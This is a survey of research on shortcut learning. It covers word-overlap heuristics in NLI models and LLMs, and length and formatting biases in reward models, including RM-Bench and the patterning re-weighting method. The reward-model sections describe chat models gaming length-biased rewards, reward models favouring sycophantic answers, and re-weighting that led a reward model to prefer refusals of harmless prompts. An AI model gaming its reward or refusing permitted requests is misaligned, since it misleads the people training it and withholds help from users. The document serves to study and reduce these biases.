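Rajaee and colleagues ran a small test of training data that is balanced but not very varied. They had BERT classify NLI pairs by filling in a blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Before any fine-tuning, it got 57.5% of the entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments in HANS right. After training on the largest of several small ordinary samples, it got all of the entailments right but only 0.1% of the non-entailments. They then trained it on 512 examples per label, spread evenly over four levels of word overlap, and it got 86.8% of the entailments and 15.8% of the non-entailments right. The bias towards "entailment"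 was weaker than with the ordinary sample, but BERT's overall HANS score stayed close to 50%.

Another of their experiments tested how much the method depends on counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. When they removed the 782 non-entailments with complete overlap from the forgettable pairs, BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailments fell from 55.9% to 50.3%. When they removed all 6,350 with at least 80% overlap, RoBERTa's fell from 69.7% to 60.8%. They conclude that such examples are not the main reason the method works. However, both models had already been trained on the removed pairs in the first round, so the result shows only that training on them again is not essential. The losses were also substantial, at about a fifth of the method's gain for BERT and two fifths for RoBERTa.

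A model can encode a feature without using it, which explains the probing results. This doesn't explain the errors at low overlap or the models' continued reliance on hidden cues, because both appear in the models' answers. For word overlap, a shortage of suitable examples seems the most convincing explanation, because it explains both the HANS constructions that re-weighting fails to fix and the errors on entailments that share few words with their premise.

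Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens when a model cannot use one cue at all. Their model estimates how likely the premise is, given the hypothesis and each possible label:

p(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p(premise | label, hypothesis) · p(label | hypothesis).

The new method sets the last factor to be equal for all labels, so the hypothesis alone can't favour any of them. The remaining bias is measured as the gap between accuracy on the full test set and accuracy on the "hard" pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. On MNLI, BERT trained in the ordinary way had a gap of 7.8 points. In published results, three de-biased models had gaps between 3.0 and 6.6 points. With BART, a pre-trained model designed for generating text, the new method reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

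However, the nearly unbiased BART model was much less accurate, scoring 64.1% on the hard pairs, compared with 78.8% for BART trained normally. Predicting an entire premise is harder than choosing a label, and most of what the model has to learn to do it is irrelevant to entailment.

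## Word-overlap shortcuts in large language models

BERT and RoBERTa have at most a few hundred million parameters and learned NLI from a labelled training set. Models with billions of parameters can often perform the task without one. A user describes the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model answers without any change to its parameters.

Prompting a model without fine-tuning it leaves no training set to re-weight, because the model learned mostly from unlabelled text. If it treats word overlap as a sign of entailment, the shortcut could come from that text, from labelled datasets that the developers used in later training, or from the examples in the prompt. If someone fine-tunes a large model on labelled pairs, they can in principle re-weight those pairs.

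### Prompted models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models that are now several generations old. Their Shortcut Suite includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three heuristics and 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs. The table shows the percentage accuracies of six of the models when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, entailment | Overlap, non-entailment | Subsequence, non-entailment | Constituent, non-entailment |
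|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 99.0 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 66.9 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had the same weakness as RoBERTa. They nearly always correctly rejected hypotheses that rearranged the premise's words, but often wrongly accepted hypotheses copied from part of the premise. Llama 2 13B almost always followed the subsequence and constituent heuristics. Mistral's high scores on non-entailments are less impressive because it also rejected almost half of the entailments.

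Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their data only partly support this. With three solved MNLI examples in the prompt, accuracy on overlap non-entailments fell with size, from 75.3% for Llama 2 7B to 48.5% for 13B and 3.6% for 70B. Without examples, the 70B model did about as well as the 7B model on these pairs and better on the other non-entailments.

Asking the models to reason step by step usually helped. On constituent non-entailments, it raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 0.8% to 41.7% and GPT-4's from 80% to 94%. However, GPT-4's accuracy on subsequence non-entailments fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

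*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no examples in the prompt. BERT, an earlier model fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 52% and 84%. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often.

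A model that has not trained on a task can rely on word overlap more than one fine-tuned for it. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) split questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD into two groups by how many words each shared with its passage, and measured the gap in accuracy between the groups. The gap was at least 4.3 points for T0, a prompted model that had not trained on SQuAD, and 1.0 point for BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD. It was 0.4 points for human annotators, so little of T0's gap can come from one group being harder.

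### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can increase a model's reliance on the word-overlap shortcut. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports that a prompted model scored around 62% on HANS before fine-tuning and below 55% after fine-tuning on 512 MNLI examples.

Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning have often set large prompted models against small fine-tuned ones. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) instead used the same models for both, Meta's OPT series from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with 16 examples each time. On HANS's lexical overlap pairs, the prompted models mostly stayed near chance. With MNLI examples, fine-tuning beat prompting by an average of 8 points at 13 billion parameters, but there was no difference at 30 billion. With more fine-tuning data, the small models improved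 only on MNLI, while the larger models also improved on HANS.

With 10,000 training pairs from SNLI, fine-tuning had a clearer cost. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, compared two commercial models before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | SNLI | Harder test sets | Easier test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
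| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

A test set counted as "harder" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which may exaggerate that model's drop. This selection rule cannot explain Gemini's drop, which was twice as large. None of these test sets isolates word overlap, so the drops could come from other artefacts in SNLI. On the harder sets, the fine-tuned models still scored well above DeBERTa-large, an encoder trained on all of SNLI, which scored 48.4%.

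### Several cues in one pair

HANS controls one surface feature at a time. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) combines several features that all favour the answer "entailment".

To find such features, they gave GPT-5.1 sets of 3,000 MNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label. On pairs with more than 80% word overlap, it answered "entailment" 43.1% of the time instead of 33.3%. This overstates the effect of overlap, because GPT-5.1 also answered "entailment" for 39% to 40% of pairs with a much shorter hypothesis or a speculative word such as "might". It may be biased towards "entailment" over "neutral" on MNLI generally.

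The MB-Ben benchmark has 6,000 premise-hypothesis pairs built from templates. Each pair has five cues: high word overlap, high semantic similarity, a hypothesis shorter than the premise, a speculative word, and a man in a mostly male occupation. In one premise, Morgan is a plumber and "builds furniture to decorate the home and save costs, using recycled wood", and the entailed hypothesis is "He might build furniture to decorate the home and save costs". In a second version, each pair has three of the five cues, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Guessing would give 33%.

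| Model | Three cues | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points with three cues, but no model gained more than about two points with five.

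Some of the low scores may come from disputable labels. In the neutral pairs, the premise gives a person's name and job but not their gender, and the hypothesis begins with "He". Sun and colleagues count these as neutral because the person might be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean the person just mentioned and answer "entailment". A model that did so every time, and made no other mistakes, would score 67%. The four models scored lower than that and made many errors on contradictions, so disputable labels cannot fully explain the low scores.

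The drop from three cues to five does not show how much overlap contributes, because the occupation cue is in every five-cue pair but only some of the three-cue pairs. That cue had the strongest effect on its own, with GPT-5.1 answering "entailment" 58.9% of the time. HANS scores are available for only one of the four models, Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.2%. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so these scores do not show how later models handle overlap.

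### Overlap inside the models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined models' internal representations instead of their answers. Each test item has three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" could have the paraphrase "The lawyer received a visit from the doctors" and the distractor "The lawyer visited the doctors". A layer passes an item if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its representation of the distractor.

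The team tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction training, and two models designed to represent texts by meaning. Shared words caused errors throughout the networks, though less often in the later layers. Instruction training mainly improved the later layers. The two specialised models were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name, but performed poorly when it changed an attribute or who did what to whom.

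Two texts can lie close together in a layer without the model confusing them in its answer, so this test alone does not show that the models follow the shortcut. The team also measured outputs. They changed one fact stored in a model's parameters, using a method called AlphaEdit, and then gave the model prompts about unrelated facts. Its most likely next word changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited one and 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Shared wording therefore made some difference, but most of the disturbance occurred without it.

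Rizwan and colleagues also tested BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts using a model's representations. In 64% of cases, it rated a distractor with much of the same wording at least as highly as a correct summary. MB-Ben uses BERTScore to define semantic similarity, so two of its five cues probably overlap heavily.

### Training on another model's examples

Datasets written by language models often have strong artefacts, so a model trained on them might rely more on shortcuts. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with two copies of Llama 2 7B. They trained one to classify MNLI pairs and the other to write new pairs in the same style. Then they trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs and tested it on HANS.

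Pairs with complete overlap made up 1.5% of the synthetic data and 0.6% of MNLI. The overlap rule was right on 92% of these pairs in the synthetic data and 90% in MNLI. The generator therefore made these pairs more common but hardly changed how well overlap predicts the label.

The classifier's reliance on word overlap did not grow consistently. Zhang and Pavlick started from six versions of the classifier, trained on anywhere from none to all of the MNLI training pairs. Only the version trained on 20,000 pairs showed the pattern they expected, in which MNLI scores rose while HANS scores fell. The version trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. In most settings, though, adding MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic pairs.

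As a control, they selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS then fell towards zero, which showed that the experiment could detect a strengthened shortcut. The experiment covers only one round of generation, and a generator trained repeatedly on its own output might drift further.

### Choosing examples

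Putting counterexamples in the prompt is the closest equivalent, for a prompted model, to giving them more weight. Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with either three random MNLI examples or examples from the same part of HANS as the test pairs. Each cell gives accuracy on entailments, then on non-entailments.

| Examples in the prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
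| MNLI | 93.3% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
| HANS | 86.3% / 90.3% | 81.7% / 56.3% | 82.3% / 35.0% |

The MNLI examples made GPT-3.5 answer "entailment" far more often, an effect that the HANS examples largely avoided. The HANS examples lowered accuracy only on the subsequence and constituent non-entailments, although Yuan and colleagues consider them worse than no examples. Averaged over both labels, they raised accuracy from 77% to 88% on overlap, from 58% to 69% on subsequences and from 54% to 59% on constituents. However, HANS has only ten templates per heuristic, so an example could share the test pair's template. Someone facing an unknown artefact could not choose examples that match so closely.

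Other methods correct a prompted model's preference for certain labels. One method, batch calibration, estimates this preference from the model's average scores over many inputs and adjusts for it. In Sun and colleagues' tests without solved examples, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the five-cue pairs from 34.2% to 41.9%, but two larger models gained less than one point. On HANS, the gains were at most 0.6 points for all three models. The best of the four methods they tried, which first has the model identify and describe its own biases, raised Qwen3-235B's HANS score by two points.

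Companies that offer fine-tuning of closed models usually let customers choose the training examples but not change the loss. Customers can still give an example more weight by repeating it. Stacey and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 500 per label. Swapping in pairs that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was least certain about raised its average score on the harder test sets by 1.5 points. Swapping in pairs that it got wrong, the idea behind Just Train Twice, did not help. When the team checked 50 examples of each kind, they disagreed with the labels of 54% of the misclassified pairs, 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. This is evidence that methods that emphasise a model's mistakes can also emphasise wrong labels.

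Replacing pairs with long, complex ones written by the model itself raised the average by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini. The average fell by 1.2 points for Command R, which received pairs written by GPT-4o-mini instead.

### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, try to remove a shortcut after training. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix from W_base to W_ft. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes the change as a sum of simple terms:

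ΔW = W_ft − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each term responds to one direction in the matrix's input, vᵢ, and changes the output in one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The method keeps only the strongest terms and adds them back to W_base. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has up to 1,000 terms, so keeping 10% leaves at most 100. The hope is that the strong terms contain most of what the model learned about the task and the weak ones contain most of the shortcut.

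They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, Quora, FEVER and toxic comments. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. Keeping 5% to 20% of the terms reduced the gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The reductions in the gap ranged from 23% for one model on MNLI to 68% on toxic comments.

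Which terms are kept seems to matter. On toxic comments, keeping the weakest terms or a random selection reduced accuracy more than keeping the strongest, for the same reduction in bias. LoRA, which from the start of training restricts the update to a few terms, did not reduce the gap at equal accuracy.

The method shortens the update without retraining or group labels. But Sun and Troitskii report the best share of terms for each combination, and finding that share requires someone to identify the test examples where the shortcut fails.

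A controlled experiment shows the method's limit. Every negative film review in the training set began with a fixed marker, and no positive review did. In the test set, half of the reviews with each label had the marker. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 88% to 51%. Keeping 5% of the terms brought it back to 87%, but only by undoing the fine-tuning. Since the marker predicted every training label, the update contained nothing worth keeping. Re-weighting would also fail here because the training set has no counterexamples.

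Some of the improvement on MNLI could have the same cause. If the original model already does the task fairly well, moving part of the way back to it can reduce the bias without much loss of accuracy. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they have not separated this effect from selective removal of the shortcut.

### When the test may be in the training data

HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, so large models may have been trained on their sentence pairs and labels. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own test sets and note that many developers do not disclose their training data.

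A large model that has seen part of HANS could do well on the remaining pairs without memorising individual pairs, yet still fail on other constructions, as BERT did after training on the HANS templates. Training on a related dataset can also make the comparison harder to interpret. Mikula and colleagues tested Flan-T5 as a prompted model and found a word-overlap gap of only 0.3 points on SQuAD, but the model's training had included SQuAD.

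Contamination would normally raise scores, so low scores remain good evidence of a weakness, but high scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4 got every overlap non-entailment example right but only 73.5% of the subsequence ones. If it had memorised all of HANS, it should have done well on both, though it may still have seen part of the dataset.

Rewording public test questions can partly check whether models have memorised them. *Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in two public sets of questions about causes and hypothetical events, then tested nine frontier models. Average accuracy fell by 29.6 points on one set and 18.0 on the other. The models may have memorised the original questions, but they may also have needed the nouns' ordinary meanings to work out the answers. The experiment did not test for word-overlap shortcuts. A cleaner test for those would use newly written sentence pairs,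 with familiar words in constructions that HANS does not contain, and keep them private until the models had answered.

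## Re-weighting preference data for reward models

Developers often train a chat model by having it write answers, scoring them with a second model, called a reward model, and adjusting the chat model to earn higher scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person, a vote or another model has picked the better one. Like NLI pairs, these pairs can contain artefacts. If the preferred answer is usually the longer one, the reward model can learn to reward length, and the chat model then learns to write longer answers.

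### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The standard training method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the chosen answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by adding points for every extra word if the longer answer is chosen more than half the time.

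In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that reward models trained on three public datasets tended to give longer answers higher scores. The preferences in WebGPT come from human raters, and those in the Stack data come from votes on technical answers on Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply. The team trained one reward model on each original dataset and another on a balanced version, removing pairs until the preferred answer was longer by any given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. They then measured the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

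| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Accuracy | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation with length | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The length rule is much less reliable than MNLI's overlap rule, which is right on 89% of pairs with complete overlap. On WebGPT, a model that used only length could lower its average loss from 0.693 to just 0.687. Reward scores can still correlate strongly with length, because a correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how much they change with it. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave nearly equal scores to both answers in most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. If a model has learned little else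 about what makes an answer good, even a weak cue can account for most of the differences between its scores.

Training a chat model on reward scores that favour long answers exaggerates that preference. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores for answers of the same length. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% when using the learned reward model. The judges were language models, which may also favour long answers.

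Like word overlap, length is relevant to the task, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. But counterexamples are far more common in preference data than in MNLI. Inverse-probability weights for WebGPT would make a pair with a shorter chosen answer count only 1.26 times as much as one with a longer chosen answer. Even so, balancing barely changed the correlation on RLCD, and on WebGPT it reduced accuracy nearly to chance. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was chosen can dominate training even in balanced data. Balancing worked best on the Stack data, where the chat model trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257) and won 57% of comparisons with the model trained on the unbalanced reward.

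### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models in a way that separates style from correctness. It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model cannot succeed just by recognising the better writer. In one example, the wrong answer differs only in saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates "quantum entanglement" instead of "quantum superposition". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

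Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Combining them gives nine comparisons per prompt, which form three splits:

| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

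A reward model that judged only by style would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal. Easy therefore resembles the entailments in HANS, where the overlap rule works, and Hard resembles the non-entailments, where it fails. HANS has no equivalent of Normal, which measures how well a reward model recognises correct answers when the correct and wrong answers are matched in style. The match is imperfect, though, as the wrong detailed answers to general-knowledge prompts average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351.

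Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models of 2024, scored 89.0% on RM-Bench's Easy setting, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It is less clear how well these scores predict the performance of chat models trained with a reward model. Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on four datasets with the chat models trained from them, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the chat models' results on other tasks.

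### How patterning chooses weights

In September 2026, a new method used RM-Bench to calculate a weight for every training pair. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, do not specify that length or formatting is the problem. They specify how the loss on each split should change, and then look for weights that would produce those changes. The method, called patterning, has four steps:

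1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Estimate how extra weight on each training pair would change the loss on each split. This estimate is the pair's susceptibility.
3. Solve for the weights that should give the desired changes.
4. Train a new reward model with those weights.

Retraining the model once for each of 74,508 pairs would be far too expensive, so the second step uses 400 slightly altered copies of the trained model. An algorithm produces them by continuing to train the model with random noise, while a penalty keeps the parameters close to their original values. Wang and colleagues record every copy's loss on each training pair and each split, and calculate

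susceptibility = −Cov(split loss, pair loss − average training loss).

The covariance is positive if copies with a low loss on the pair also tend to have a low loss on the split. Four invented copies illustrate the calculation for a training pair A:

| Copy | Pair A's loss minus training average | Easy loss | Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
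| 4 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The Hard losses average 1.2. We multiply each copy's deviation from that average by its figure for pair A, then average the four products to get (0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.02. The susceptibility for Hard is therefore −0.02, and the same calculation gives +0.02 for Easy. Extra weight on pair A would favour models like copy 1, which do better on Hard and worse on Easy.

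The third step has many solutions, because there are thousands of weights and only a few losses to control. Suppose there are four training pairs, and the aim is to raise the Easy loss by 0.02 and lower the Hard loss by 0.02. (A constant factor is left out.)

| Pair | Easy susceptibility | Hard susceptibility | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | −0.02 | 1.5 |
| B | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0.5 |
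| C | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1 |
| D | +0.02 | +0.02 | 1 |

Raising A's weight to 2 and leaving the others alone would also work. The pseudo-inverse, a standard tool for equations with many solutions, selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which here divides the change between A and B. The general formula is

weights = 1 + α · χ⁺ · dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, dμ lists the desired changes and α sets the strength.

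Pair C would help on both splits, but it gets no extra weight because the target is to improve one split at the expense of the other. The same thing happened with magpie_ultra, a real group of 22,624 training pairs. These pairs generally lowered the losses on RM-Bench, but they helped Easy more than Hard, so patterning tended to reduce their weights.

### Results for Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B language model on the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. Their main target is to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, in the proportions +2, −1 and −2. A finer target sets separate changes for 15 losses, one for each split in each of five subject areas. The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with different prompts and answers.

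| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the main target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The fall on Easy is an intended effect of the target, since a reward model that stops relying on style loses the advantage style gave it there. But accuracy on Normal did not rise, so the new model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers.

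On code prompts, Normal accuracy was only 52%, close to guessing, and the weights barely changed Hard accuracy (29.1% to 29.4%). The reward model had apparently learned too little about correct code to rely on anything but style. On general-knowledge prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy fell to 65.5%, so neither style had an advantage on average. Normal accuracy was higher, at 74.3%, which suggests that style still affected the scores of individual answers.

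About 5% of the weights were negative, or 18% with the finer target. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the two answers, so the new model learned to prefer the one that had originally lost. A swap is not quite equivalent to a negative weight. If a model scores the original winner two points higher, the swapped pair produces a gradient about seven times as large as a negative weight would.

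### Long answers and short refusals

The main target had one severe side effect, a drop in accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for harmless prompts that sound alarming. For these prompts, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, the right answer is a helpful reply and the wrong one is a refusal.

A helpful reply is usually much longer than a refusal, so weights that work against length could teach a reward model to prefer refusals. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. They found 2,112, less than 3% of the data. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, which trained the model to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight of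 0.56, so length explains only part of the reduction.

To test the explanation, the team set all 2,112 weights back to 1 and retrained. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is good evidence that those pairs caused most of the drop. With the finer target, the drop was only 1.7 points, but the loss on RewardBench 2 was 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

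### What was held out

The weights come from losses on all 1,327 RM-Bench prompts, and the reported gains are on the same prompts. The reward model never trains on the RM-Bench answers, but the weights may still suit their particular style and subject matter. Calculating the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half would have been a better check.

Wang and colleagues did not use RewardBench 2 to calculate the weights, but they consulted it when choosing the target and its strength, so they describe it as a validation benchmark. It also measures general accuracy rather than resistance to style, and Ravuru and Srivastava found surface correlations in its data too. Scores on it fell with both targets, which indicates that patterning reduced general accuracy but does not confirm that it removed the bias. The finer target is more worrying because it raised the overall RM-Bench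 score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. A gentler version of the three-loss target gained 9.2 points on Hard and lost only 0.2 on RewardBench 2. The study did not use any of the new reward models to train a chat model.

It is also unclear whether patterning is better than weighting pairs by length alone. Wang and colleagues tried a length-only formula, which raised Hard by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. However, the formula was extreme, giving a weight of about −1.5 to a pair whose chosen answer had a length advantage one standard deviation above average. If the effects were proportional to strength, a length formula about 40% as strong would match patterning's gain on Hard in the same run, while lowering Easy by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 by about 4. Patterning lowered them by 13.6 and 1.5 points in that run. This is a rough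 estimate, and a tuned length formula might do better. It would also need much less compute, because estimating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

### Using the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models. The table gives the changes in percentage points with the main target.

| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
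|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on other Gemma models as on the original model, so they can be calculated once and reused for several models. They had little effect on Llama, where the gain on Hard is less than twice its standard error of 1.6 points. Llama had somewhat less bias to correct, with a gap of 39.6 points between Easy and Hard, compared with 45.2 for Gemma 2 9B, but that difference seems too small to explain such a weak effect. If the weights simply removed an artefact from the data, they should have helped Llama more, so they probably depend partly on what Gemma models learn from these pairs.

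### Other ways to reduce length and format bias

Simpler methods re-weight pairs by answer length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides the pairs by whether the chosen answer is the longer one, samples from both groups to get a more even mix, and adds a length penalty to the loss. Methods that train a chat model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, can also weight each pair by the difference in length. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns weights for preference data to deal with wrong labels and differences in how much examples matter, rather than with length.

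Other work changes the training objective instead. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training and reports better results than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and its method narrows the gap between them. None of these results is directly comparable with patterning's score on RM-Bench Hard.

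In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edit the reward model's internal representations while it scores an answer, without changing its training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a representation down into many features, few of which are active at once. Using 500 answers with and without Markdown, they find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero. Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal.

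The largest gain on Hard in those tests was 10.3 points, but they used different reward models from the patterning study. SteerRM's results also suggest how much a method can gain from using the benchmark itself. On one reward model, Hard rose by 9.2 points when the 500 examples were newly written and by 13.2 when they came from RM-Bench. The 13.2-point gain is the fairer comparison for patterning's 14.2. SteerRM also needs no retraining.

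Collecting better data has produced much larger gains. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. According to scores that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B reached 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Unlike the re-weighted models, it improved greatly on Normal, so it must have become better at recognising correct answers as well as less dependent on style.

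High scores on RM-Bench do not rule out other biases, or even length bias in other settings. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user). It also found preferences for the styles of particular language models and for answers in a certain order. A simple correction to the trained models' internal representations reduced some of these biases but not others.
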